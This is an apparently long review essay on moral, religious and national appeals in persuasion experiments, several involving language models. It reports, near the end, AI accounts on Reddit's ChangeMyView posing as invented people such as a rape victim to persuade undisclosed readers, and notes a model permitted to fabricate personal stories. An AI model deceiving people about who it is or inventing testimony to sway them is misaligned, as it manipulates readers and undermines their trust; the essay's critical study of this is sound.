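Xu, Mulder and colleagues pooled studies of moral appeals, whether or not the appeals matched the audience's values. The University of Groningen's summary, *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), reports that the appeals had a small positive effect on behaviour. They worked better when they stressed that not complying is wrong or mentioned what most other people do, and worse when they sounded pushy. The "shameful" blood notice stresses the wrong of not complying by condemning letting a patient go without.

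Xu and colleagues found no condition in which the average effect was negative. This is consistent with the backfire that Reinero and colleagues found, because an argument can backfire among readers whose values the writer guessed wrongly without making the average effect across all readers negative.

### When a model does the matching

A language model can ask about someone's values and rewrite its case within seconds, which makes canvassing much cheaper. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* In November 2024, they had 2,877 American adults fill in a questionnaire on the five moral foundations, then randomly assigned them to two groups. The treatment group had a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model each person's moral profile and instructed it to argue for transgender rights in matching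 terms, following the listen-first pattern of deep canvassing. The control group went straight to the final questions.

| Outcome | Straight after the conversation | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0–100 | +3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | +1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for legal rights, standard deviations | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | +0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to act, standard deviations | +0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

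These estimates adjust for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded within a week. The estimates for warmth and willingness to act did shrink, but the estimate for legal rights stayed the same. It became less certain because more than half of the participants didn't return, and the follow-up was too small to tell whether that effect lasted.

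About 12% of the treatment group quit before the first set of final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people quit because they disliked the conversation, those who stayed would look more supportive than the full group. Under the worst assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero.

A bigger problem for research on moral reframing is that every conversation was meant to match the person's values, while the control group had no conversation at all. The experiment shows that a conversation with GPT-4o can change attitudes for a short time but, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the matching helped.

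The transcripts offer some indirect evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how much GPT-4o had relied on each moral foundation, and fairness scored highest in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person valued most. GPT-4o gave slightly more weight to loyalty, authority or purity when talking to people who scored high on that foundation. A person's top two values were both among the conversation's top two in 36% of cases, one was in 48%, and neither was in 16%. Like the human writers in 2015, the model mostly kept to its usual moral vocabulary, even though it had the other person's profile and had been told to use it.

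A full match on the top two values was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth right after the conversation than no match. By the following week, matching no longer predicted any further gain. Matching may not have caused the initial difference. GPT-4o argued from fairness with nearly everyone, so it mainly matched people who already valued fairness, and they may be easier to persuade on this subject. The researchers adjusted for people's fairness and care scores, which weakens this explanation but can't remove every difference between people with and without a match.

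The facts varied with the values here too. In the researchers' example conversation about authority, GPT-4o cites the American Medical Association and research from Harvard. In their example about loyalty, it describes a mother who grew closer to her transgender son. The instructions allowed the model to simulate personal stories, so a more moving conversation might also be less truthful.

To isolate the effect of matching, researchers could give the model a fixed set of facts and randomly assign the moral foundation it argues from, so that some people receive an argument that matches their moral profile by chance. Researchers would also need to check the transcripts, since a model instructed to argue from loyalty may go back to arguing from fairness.

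### Hardening an opinion into a moral conviction

A moral argument can change both which opinion people hold and whether they hold it as a *moral conviction*, an attitude based on their beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure moral conviction separately from agreement because two people can be equally opposed to a new tax while only one of them thinks it immoral.

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) measured both in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Participants read about software that watches for crime or helps employers choose staff. The control group read a neutral description. Other groups read the same description followed by either moral objections, such as harm or unfair bias, or practical objections about cost and inefficiency. The table shows differences from the control group in standard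 deviations.

| Experiment and message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1: loss of liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1: cost | −0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 2: harm and unfairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2: cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: harm and unfairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3: cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical objections lowered support by similar amounts but had opposite effects on conviction. A test that measured only agreement would have missed this difference.

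The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants chose one of six policies, from full use of the hiring software to none, and could earn money only if an opponent chose the same one. People who had read the moral message offered their opponents 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group did. They were also more favourable to a political candidate who refused to compromise, but not significantly less favourable to one who would negotiate, so the evidence on compromise is weaker than the evidence on conviction.

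The messages again differed in facts, since the moral ones mentioned bias and the practical ones mentioned expense. Someone who learns that software discriminates has a moral reason to object to it, so a stronger conviction may be a sensible response. The messages were also not matched to each reader's values, as they are in moral reframing, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The topics were also fairly new. Opinions on abortion, which many people already treat as a moral matter, may harden less.

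Whether hardening is harmful depends on the purpose. A blood service might be glad if donors came to see giving as a duty, but a mediator in a dispute over where to build a clinic would not want both sides to leave more convinced that the other is immoral.

Two questions can measure whether a message leads people to treat their position as a matter of principle. Kodapanakkal and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and how closely it was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. Crabtree and colleagues didn't measure this, so it isn't known whether GPT-4o's appeals to fairness had this effect. Researchers should ask both questions before and after the message and report the answers separately for people who still disagree with it. A moral argument that fails to persuade someone might still moralize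 their original view, which would make them harder to persuade the next time.

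## Appeals to religion and nation in experiments with people

A writer can add religious or national wording to a message without changing the rest, whereas reframing an argument usually changes its facts. In an experiment with late-paying credit card customers of an Islamic bank in Indonesia, adding a sentence that called non-payment unjust got more people to pay, and it worked about as well without the Prophet's name as with it. In an experiment on Twitter, an appeal to shared religion reduced abuse of Shia Muslims only when it came with an endorsement from religious leaders. Reminders of national identity have made Americans a little warmer towards the other party in some experiments and had no detectable effect in others.

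### Late payers at an Islamic bank

For *Moral Incentives in Credit Card Debt Repayment* (2019), Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues worked with the bank that issues Indonesia's most popular Islamic credit card. Customers who missed a payment had ten days to make it. If they didn't, the bank blocked the card, charged a fee and reported them to the national credit registry, which generally kept them from borrowing from banks for at least two years. Two days before the deadline, the bank sent randomly chosen late payers one of several text messages. The control group received only the reminder that every late payer had received a week earlier.

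The main message quoted a saying of the Prophet that calls it an injustice to leave a debt unpaid when one can pay it, named the religious text it came from, and asked the customer to pay. In the control group, 66% of customers missed the deadline. The share was 4.4 percentage points lower among the 2,244 customers who received the message, so about one in fifteen of those who would have missed the deadline paid in time. Customers were paying real money, and both the message and the payment were private, so they had no one to impress.

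This comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of religion, because the message was also a second reminder and a moral judgement, and customers might have taken it as a sign that the bank was becoming more serious about collecting payment. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore sent other customers messages that contained only some of these elements. Every message asked the customer to pay.

| Text message | Customers | Moral statement about debt | Religious wording | Change in missed deadlines, in points |
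|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reminder | 1,362 | No | No | Not significant |
| Saying of the Prophet on another subject | 1,000 | No | Yes | Not significant |
| Saying about debt, everyday word for "injustice", no source | 1,186 | Yes | No | −3.9 |
| Saying about debt, religious word for "injustice", no source | 1,180 | Yes | Slight | −3.9 |
| Saying about debt, with the Prophet's name and the source | 2,244 | Yes | Yes | −4.1 |

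The last figure is 4.1 and not 4.4 because it covers only the months in which the bank sent all three moral versions.

Apart from the fourth row, the table covers every combination of moral statement and religious wording. Religious wording had no detectable effect alone and added about 0.2 points to the moral statement's effect. If the researchers had compared only the last message with the control group, they could easily have credited religion with an effect that a secular sentence also produces. A test of a religious or national appeal therefore needs to compare it with a message that makes the same request for the same reasons without the religion or the nation, rather than with a group that receives nothing.

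The estimate of 0.2 points is imprecise, however. The 95% interval for the ratio of the secular version's effect to the religious version's runs from 0.11 to 1.40, so the secular sentence might be only about a tenth as effective as the religious one, or 40% more effective. Religion most likely added little, but 1,186 customers were too few to be sure.

Customers might also have taken the secular version as religious, since an Islamic bank had sent it. The researchers read it to a sample of customers by phone and asked who might have said it. Of these, 76% didn't know and 20% named a religious figure or institution, including the bank. The message therefore probably didn't carry a hidden religious meaning, although people may still respond well to moral language of any kind when it comes from an Islamic bank.

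Ideally, the researchers would have compared customers who cared a great deal about religion with those who cared little, but their survey was too small, so they compared more and less religious provinces. The moral messages lowered missed deadlines by 4.6 points in the less religious provinces. The reduction was 1.1 points larger in the more religious ones, but that difference could easily be chance. A province's religiosity is a poor substitute for how strongly each customer identifies with their religion, because devout and indifferent customers live in both kinds of province.

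Two other explanations look weak. If the message had worked as a threat, customers who received it should have thought the bank more determined to collect. In a small phone survey, 59% rated the bank as highly committed to collecting debts, compared with 76% of the control group, and the difference was not significant. If the message had worked by teaching people something, it should have had no effect the second time. Among 898 customers who had already received it and were late again, those who received it again missed the deadline 4.1 percentage points less often than those who didn't. That difference isn't significant, but it is close to the original effect.

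The bank's message is also not quite an identity appeal, because it cites an authority whom Muslims accept without saying that paying one's debts is part of being a Muslim. The religious blood notice, by contrast, says that loving one's neighbour is part of being a Christian. The bank experiment is therefore better evidence about religious authority than about religious belonging.

### Religious leaders against sectarian abuse

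Religious authority mattered much more in Siegel and Badaan (2020), *#No2Sectarianism*. The researchers found 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. In February 2018, they used an account named Mohammed Ahmed to send messages against such language to all but a control group. One version mentioned no shared identity. Others appealed to a common Arab identity or a common religious identity, each with or without an endorsement from prominent figures. The same account sent every message, so the sender's identity did not vary.

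This experiment also measured behavior, by counting the anti-Shia tweets each user posted. The table shows how much that count changed compared with the control group. Before the experiment, users averaged 2.0 such tweets over a period as long as the one in the first column, and 2.8 over a period as long as the one in the second.

| Message | Days 2–7 | Days 8–14 |
|---|---|---|
| No shared identity | −0.1 | −0.8 |
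| Arab identity | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Arab identity, endorsed | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Religious identity | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Religious identity, endorsed | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Only the endorsed religious message had a significant effect, and it was still detectable a month later.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. On the first day, users who received the endorsed religious message posted about 0.93 fewer anti-Shia tweets than on the day before treatment, but the whole sample had averaged only 0.78. This group must have started above the average, and people who have just been unusually active tend to post less afterwards anyway. The endorsed message was still associated with fewer anti-Shia tweets after Siegel and Badaan adjusted for earlier tweets, so chance differences at the start don't fully explain the result. The reduction was roughly 50% to 75%, depending on the period, if their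 coefficients are logarithms.

The cause is harder to identify because no group received a leader's endorsement without an appeal to identity. The endorsed Arab message failed, so an endorsement isn't enough in general, but the religious and Arab messages had different endorsers. A religious leader who condemned the slurs without mentioning a common faith might have been just as effective.

Siegel and Badaan found no significant effect in the first two weeks among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. They suggest that criticism on Twitter may not be enough where sectarian violence is part of daily life, and they also warn that the sample was small. The small sample looks like the stronger explanation, because the estimated effect of the endorsed religious message was broadly similar in size to the one in the Gulf. With 183 users, an effect that large could easily fail to reach significance.

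The researchers also tested the messages in a survey of 500 Lebanese adults, which mainly measured their opinions of tweets. The control group rated sectarian tweets 4.4 on average and tweets against sectarianism 8.7. The endorsed religious message lowered the first rating by 1.1 and raised the second by 1.3, but had no clear effect on people's willingness to share either kind of tweet. An appeal to Lebanese identity without an endorsement was meant to lower the rating of sectarian tweets but raised it by 0.8.

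The Prophet's name hardly mattered at the bank, possibly because most people already accept that they should pay their debts and only need a reminder. A religious leader did matter on Twitter, perhaps because people who post slurs believe that other believers approve of slurs, and a religious leader is well placed to correct that belief. Siegel and Badaan similarly suggest that leaders show people what behaviour their community accepts. If so, the endorsement worked partly by giving users information, and a test of identity appeals would have to hold that information constant.

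### Reminders of being American

Experiments on national identity have mostly reminded people of that identity without asking them to do anything. In *Americans, Not Partisans*, Levendusky (2018) tested whether reminding Democrats and Republicans that they are American would make them dislike each other less. He explains in Good Authority's *Will Trump's Fourth of July speech soften or sharpen Americans' partisan divisions?* that a Democrat usually thinks of Republicans as a rival group, but may see them as fellow members when thinking of a larger group that includes both.

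He ran three survey experiments. In the simplest, he only asked people how American they felt before asking about the parties. In another, he had them describe why they were proud to be American. The most elaborate experiment raised ratings of the other party by about 5 degrees on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, and the other two had smaller effects. The participants belonged to the shared group by definition, and the experiments measured their feelings rather than their behavior.

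Writing about national pride raised Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama, who was then president, but not Democrats' ratings. This counts against the explanation that the writing simply put people in a generous mood, which should have raised his ratings in both parties. However, thinking about America also brings up patriotism, and Levendusky accepted that his design could not fully separate the two.

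For evidence from outside the laboratory, he used a 2008 election survey of about 6,000 people, each interviewed on a randomly chosen day. People interviewed close to the Fourth of July rated the other party's presidential candidate between 1.7 and 3.6 points higher, depending on how he defined "close". Their ratings of their own candidate did not change.

In *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020) looked for the same effect in 2019. They surveyed 363 Americans up to nine times between May and September and asked how willing they were to befriend people from the other party. The answers did not change detectably around the holiday.

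By the usual standard of significance, this small study had an 84% chance of detecting the largest of Levendusky's effects and a 29% chance of detecting the smallest. The researchers had committed to a stricter standard, which made detection less likely. But their estimates for the day and the week around the holiday were precise enough to exclude his largest effect and, with conventional 95% intervals, even his smallest, so low power alone does not explain the null result.

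Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels's result may still not contradict the original. They asked about friendship with ordinary voters, while the 2008 survey asked about candidates. The holiday had also changed. In 2008 both candidates talked about working across party lines, but in 2019 President Trump marked the day with a military-style parade that many Americans saw in partisan terms. They tested only the holiday, so their result also provides little evidence about the effect of asking people directly why they are proud to be American.

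In *Recognizing What Is (Not) Shared*, Versteegen adapted Levendusky's reminder of shared national identity for nationally representative samples in six Western democracies. It did not reduce polarisation. He argues that partisan thinking overrides attempts to evoke something shared, and that conservatives often think of the nation in ethnic terms, while liberals tend to be wary of national identity altogether.

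In *The Unifying Magic of the Unwaved Flag*, Bergström, Gustavsson and Breidahl used a subtler reminder, a picture of the national flag on a pole or on a birthday cake. In Sweden, both pictures made people less inclined to keep their distance from political opponents, but neither changed how much people disliked the other parties or what traits they saw in those parties' supporters. In Denmark, neither picture affected any of the three measures. An effect on one measure in one of two countries is weak support, though the researchers had registered their prediction in advance.

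In a 2024 interview with Grossmann, *Can American identity reduce partisan animosity?*, Levendusky still held that reminders of a shared identity improve people's views of the other side. Overall, the evidence supports an effect of a few points in some American samples and gives little reason to expect one elsewhere. None of these reminders gave people a reason to support a policy, so an actual appeal to patriotism could have a larger or smaller effect.

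### Patriotic reasons to protect nature

Wolsko and colleagues (2016) gave liberal and conservative Americans persuasive messages about protecting the environment. One version presented conservation as a matter of patriotism, respect for authority and keeping nature pure, while another appealed to care and fairness. Conservatives who read the patriotic version became more favourable to environmental protection than other conservatives did. The researchers measured attitudes to climate change, intentions to conserve, and behaviour when participants were given a chance to donate.

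The request was the same in each version, but the patriotic one combined three moral values, so it may have succeeded more because of purity or authority than because of its appeal to the nation. It also gave conservatives different reasons, rather than just putting the same reasons in national language. The later experiment by Kim and colleagues separated the three values but was too small to show whether loyalty alone helps, so it is still unclear whether patriotic environmental appeals work.

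### Arguments that a party's leader opposes

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether a message persuades American partisans less when they learn that their party's leader disagrees with it. If group loyalty governs how people take in arguments, the message should lose most of its effect. On two dozen policy issues, participants read either a message with arguments and evidence for one side or no message. The researchers also told some of them that their leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side.

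The arguments persuaded partisans about as much when their leader opposed the arguments as when the researchers didn't mention the leader. This is strong evidence against the idea that people stop listening to reasons that conflict with their group. It also fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models do well with facts on political subjects.

The leaders' positions also affected people's views, often more than the arguments did. People seemed to treat the message and the leader's view as separate pieces of information and add them up. For example, if an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 5, someone exposed to both ends up 1 point less supportive. An observer who saw only that drop would think the argument had failed, even though it had raised support by 4 points.

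In the experiment, loyalty did not stop arguments from working, but a cue from a group's leader changed opinions without any argument. Researchers usually separate the two effects by varying argument and cue independently, so that some people receive the argument, some the cue, some both and some neither. Tappin and colleagues did this with party leaders, and the bank did something similar with religion and morality.

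A leader's position still differs from an appeal to group membership because it can be evidence about a policy's merits. Republicans who learn that Trump opposes a bill may infer that it has flaws they haven't noticed. They have no reason to infer this from "Republicans should oppose this bill" unless they trust whoever wrote it.

### Readers outside the group

A message to the public also reaches people outside the group it names. Fewer than 10% of the Indonesian bank's customers were non-Muslim. Bursztyn and colleagues found no sign that these customers responded differently to the religious message, but could not estimate their response precisely.

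The religious message could have made non-Muslims several percentage points less likely to pay without the researchers noticing. As a rough calculation, if a tenth of each group were non-Muslims, about 224 of them received the message and 412 were in the control group. With about two-thirds missing the deadline, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of that size extends nearly 8 points either side of the estimate. The effect would also have been hard to see in the overall average, since a 5-point drop among a tenth of customers changes the average by half a point.

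Customers showed little sign of general resentment. Four in five said they would like to receive the same message again, whether it was a moral message or a plain reminder. Those who received the main moral message used their cards about as much as the control group in the following month. But an average over all customers could hide irritation in a small minority.

In the Twitter experiment, the message that appealed to no shared identity provoked a backlash among users who followed many people who posted anti-Shia content. Those who received it posted 0.6 more anti-Shia tweets on the first day than the control group. Among other users, those who received it posted 0.9 fewer. The endorsed religious message reduced such tweets in both sets of users. So people can react badly to criticism from a stranger, and an appeal to something they share with the speaker may sometimes soften that reaction.

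An identity cue can also increase disagreement between groups without repelling either of them. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of 12,960 Americans to an economic or a cultural conflict without giving them any new information about it. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by between 8% and 35%. If two groups had started 20 points apart, that increase would widen the gap to between 21.6 and 27 points.

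Gennaioli and colleagues attribute the change to stereotypes. When people think of themselves as members of one side, they move towards the opinions they associate with it. Some people also moved across the divide between conservatives and progressives, because the newly prominent conflict put them in a different group from their usual one. These shifts could leave the average opinion unchanged. The experiment gives the clearest evidence here that group identity can change policy opinions without new facts. But it made a conflict prominent, so the result may not extend to appeals that name no opponent, such as "Canadians look after one another".

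Versteegen's account of liberals and conservatives implies that some citizens would be put off by a patriotic message even though it describes them correctly. A test of the national blood notice would therefore need answers from at least three groups: citizens who care about being Canadian, citizens who don't, and residents who are not citizens. The last two groups might respond similarly.

### Offering money for what is sacred

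Psychologists call a value *sacred* when people refuse to trade it for material benefits, however large. To study such values, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the participant's side to give up something important, such as land or refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money, and others added a symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims.

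Adding money to a deal made participants who held the disputed value sacred angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, whereas on an ordinary view of bargaining it should make the deal better. The symbolic concession reduced their opposition, although it brought them no material gain. Participants who did not hold the value sacred had no such aversion to the money.

These results concern opinions about imagined agreements in an especially bitter conflict, so they don't carry over directly to everyday persuasion. At the Indonesian bank, the most effective message appealed to customers' material interests. It warned them about the credit registry and reduced missed deadlines by 9.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the religious message in the same months. The bank also offered 336 customers a rebate worth half their minimum payment. In the month of the offer, the rebate reduced missed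 deadlines by an estimated 2.1 points and the religious message by 5.4, but the rebate group was too small to show whether the two effects really differed. Nothing suggests that customers found the offer insulting. Most people probably see credit card debt as a practical matter with a moral side, not as something they would refuse to trade for money.

An appeal to a sacred value is most likely to backfire when the persuader also offers an incentive. A mosque that asks its members to keep a historic burial ground might raise support with a religious appeal. But a developer who cites the same faith and offers to pay for moving the graves might provoke more opposition than one who offers nothing. Before testing such messages, researchers can ask participants whether any benefit would justify giving up the value, then report the offer's effect separately for those who say no.

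## When the speaker claims or is given a group identity

An appeal to national identity may work differently coming from a fellow citizen than from a foreigner. Experiments that varied how the speaker was described have had mixed results. Americans changed their views about as much after debating a chatbot labelled Chinese as one labelled American. But warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it about a quarter less persuasive. On Reddit, AI accounts often invented identities for themselves, but we can't tell from the public records whether this helped them persuade anyone.

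### The message and the speaker

What a message says about a group can vary independently of which group its speaker belongs to, as four versions of the blood notice show:

| | Speaker's nationality not given | Speaker said to be Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| **No appeal** | If you are free at some point today, please come and give. | I'm Canadian. If you are free at some point today, please come and give. |
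| **National appeal** | Looking after one another is part of being Canadian, so please come and give. | I'm Canadian. Looking after one another is part of being Canadian, so please come and give. |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the identity appeal, and comparing the columns gives the effect of source identity. The two may also reinforce each other, because people may accept a reminder of their duties from a fellow group member but resent the same reminder from an outsider. Only an experiment with all four versions can detect this interaction.

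Researchers can give a speaker an identity in three ways. With a *label*, they tell participants who the speaker is or, if it is a model, who made it, and leave the message unchanged. With a *role*, they instruct a model to write as a member of the group would, which usually changes its arguments as well as its tone. With a *claim*, the speaker says in the message that they belong to the group. Claims often include testimony. A speaker who writes "I'm a nurse, and I've seen us run out of blood" tells readers their profession and also gives them a reason to believe there is a shortage.

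### One chatbot with two nationalities

Labels allow the cleanest comparison. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate for three rounds with a chatbot introduced as either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. Participants debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

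The average rating rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's position. Every participant talked to a persuading chatbot, so some of that rise might have happened without any persuasion. This doesn't affect the comparison between labels, which showed no significant difference (p = 0.30).

A result like this can mean that the label had no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, the smallest difference they had designed the study to detect. The difference was significantly below the upper limit and significantly above the lower one, as the test requires (p = 0.037).

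However, the limit of 0.28 standard deviations is wide. Judging by the published statistics, changes in attitude had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the limit is about five points, or half of the average shift. A Chinese label could make a chatbot noticeably less persuasive and still fall within it. Liu and colleagues also calculated that their results were 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. But they treated very large effects as plausible, which makes a small effect look like none.

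The transcripts give more precise evidence. GPT-5.5 rated how far each of the participants' 1,209 replies agreed with the statement under debate, without knowing which label the participant had seen. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position by almost exactly the same amount under both labels, and the data rule out a difference as large as 0.20 standard deviations. Only ten replies insulted the chatbot or its origin, and these were about equally common under both labels. The ratings are an imperfect measure, because they were only modestly related to the changes participants reported themselves.

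The label did affect trust before the conversation began. Participants rated the Chinese chatbot 0.26 standard deviations lower on human-like trust, which covers honesty and good intentions, but rated the two chatbots equally on competence. Liu and colleagues suggest that people cared more about the chatbot's competence than its motives because they treated it as a tool. The introduction may also have helped, since it praised the chatbot as an example of its country's technological achievement.

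Contrary to what Liu and colleagues expected, the Chinese label didn't matter most to people high in *collective narcissism*, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. These people changed their minds less under either label, but the researchers hadn't predicted this association, and it accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Collective narcissism differs from how strongly someone identifies with a group, because a person can care deeply about being American without feeling that the world undervalues America. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people who identify strongly with their country respond to a foreign speaker.

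It also provides little evidence about national appeals, because the chatbot never made one. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, and it is hard to generalise from only two topics. A chatbot labelled Chinese might meet more resistance if it argued about Taiwan or told Americans what patriotism requires.

### A warning about the other party

Labels can reduce persuasion when they give people a reason to expect unfair treatment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT argued against an economic belief that each participant held and most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this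 message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than with no warning (interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who abandoned the belief altogether fell from 34% to 22%.

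People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign that they were defending their side. But someone who learns that a model was trained mostly on the other party's material also has good reason to check its arguments, whatever they feel about that party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with a message, shown to another group, that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction, which its makers tried to correct. So the direction of the bias mattered, but participants might have been responding to the other party or to the prospect of one-sided evidence.

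Liu and colleagues suggest that their result differs because Americans feel less hostile towards China than towards the opposing party. But the two results may not conflict, because a 28% reduction in the shift Liu and colleagues measured would be about three points, which is too small for their equivalence test to rule out.

### Models that play partisans

Giving a model a partisan role has made its messages little more persuasive, at least when they don't reveal the role. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, instructed GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. It wrote messages of around 187 words for and against three statements, one of which was that American elections are mostly rigged. About half of the 4,955 participants were Democrats and half were Republicans,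 so some read messages from a model playing a member of their own party and others from a model playing a member of the opposing party.

The table shows how many more points on a 100-point scale the messages moved people when the role matched the reader's party. A negative number means they moved people less.

| Matched role compared with | Messages for the statements | Messages against the statements |
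|---|---|---|
| Mismatched role | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| No role | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| Political consultants | +4.2 | +1.1 |

Only the 4.2-point advantage over consultants was statistically significant, and it isn't evidence that role-play makes GPT-4 more persuasive, because GPT-4 also beat the consultants when it wasn't given a role. All the consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4 outdid them mainly on right-leaning positions, which the consultants may have been worse at defending.

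A matched role did beat a mismatched one by a significant margin on two positions: 4.3 points when GPT-4 argued that elections are rigged, and 3.7 points when it argued against vaccine mandates. Both positions lean right. However, each condition had three messages per issue, so an unusually good or bad message could account for part of the difference.

The experiment is a weak test of source identity because the researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal its party, and readers identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time. It mainly tested whether partisan language and arguments work better on members of that party, which is close to moral reframing. The researchers acknowledge that openly stating party membership might be more persuasive.

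In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties. They separately randomised whether the chatbot supported the participant's party and whether it agreed with the participant on the issue. This is valuable because in ordinary politics people expect their own side to agree with them, so the effects of party and opinion are hard to separate.

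The chatbot's party affected how people felt about the parties. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, those who talked to an agreeing one from the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. Those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party felt 2.3 points colder towards their party. Most of the effects had disappeared by the time of a survey at least a month later.

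The researchers found no sign that any version changed people's views on the issue, even when the chatbot that disagreed with them claimed to be from their own party. The conversations had at most four exchanges, and people had picked issues they cared about, so their opinions may have been hard to change. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI. A chatbot's claim to speak as a Republican gives them little evidence of what real Republicans think, whereas the religious leaders in Siegel and Badaan's Twitter experiment could speak for a real community.

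### Invented people on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts pose as ordinary users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view. According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply:

| Reply | What the model had to work with | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
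|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13% to 25%) |
| Generic | The post | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Community-aligned | The post and training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% (2% to 3%) |

Another model guessed the personal details from each author's last 100 posts and comments, but the personalised replies did about as well as the generic ones. The comparison with people is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomise who replied. They also dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people were more likely to delete posts after certain kinds of reply, the rates could be misleading.

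Some of the accounts used invented identities. The forum moderators' announcement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. They told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

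The moderators published the details in April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university judged the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without asking again. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers eventually decided not to publish their results.

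### How often the accounts used identity

Reddit let the moderators release the accounts' comments, which are an unusual record of what models write when they are asked to persuade and readers don't know they are models. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) coded 1,532 of these comments for two uses of identity. *Identity targeting* means referring to characteristics of the person addressed, such as their religion, race or politics. *Identity adoption* means claiming an identity in the first person, as in "I am a veteran".

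They found targeting, adoption or both in 67.2% of comments. Targeting appeared in 46.1% and adoption in 42.9%, so about 22% contained both.

These figures cover much more than appeals to religion or nation. Adoption includes claims about jobs and personal experience, so "I work in tech" could count. Some published examples of targeting only mention a group. One comment counts because it discusses teenagers who seek mental health diagnoses, and another because it refers to "Abrahamic faiths", though the person addressed may not belong to either group. Probably well below 46% of comments told readers what their own group membership required of them.

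The identity labels also had less checking than the paper's main agreement figure suggests. A Llama model did all the coding. The main figure, a kappa of 0.835, shows that two people agreed well when they judged the model's labels for errors of reasoning, such as generalising from a single anecdote. For the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing identity and 50 that it had not. They saw no systematic errors but give no kappa.

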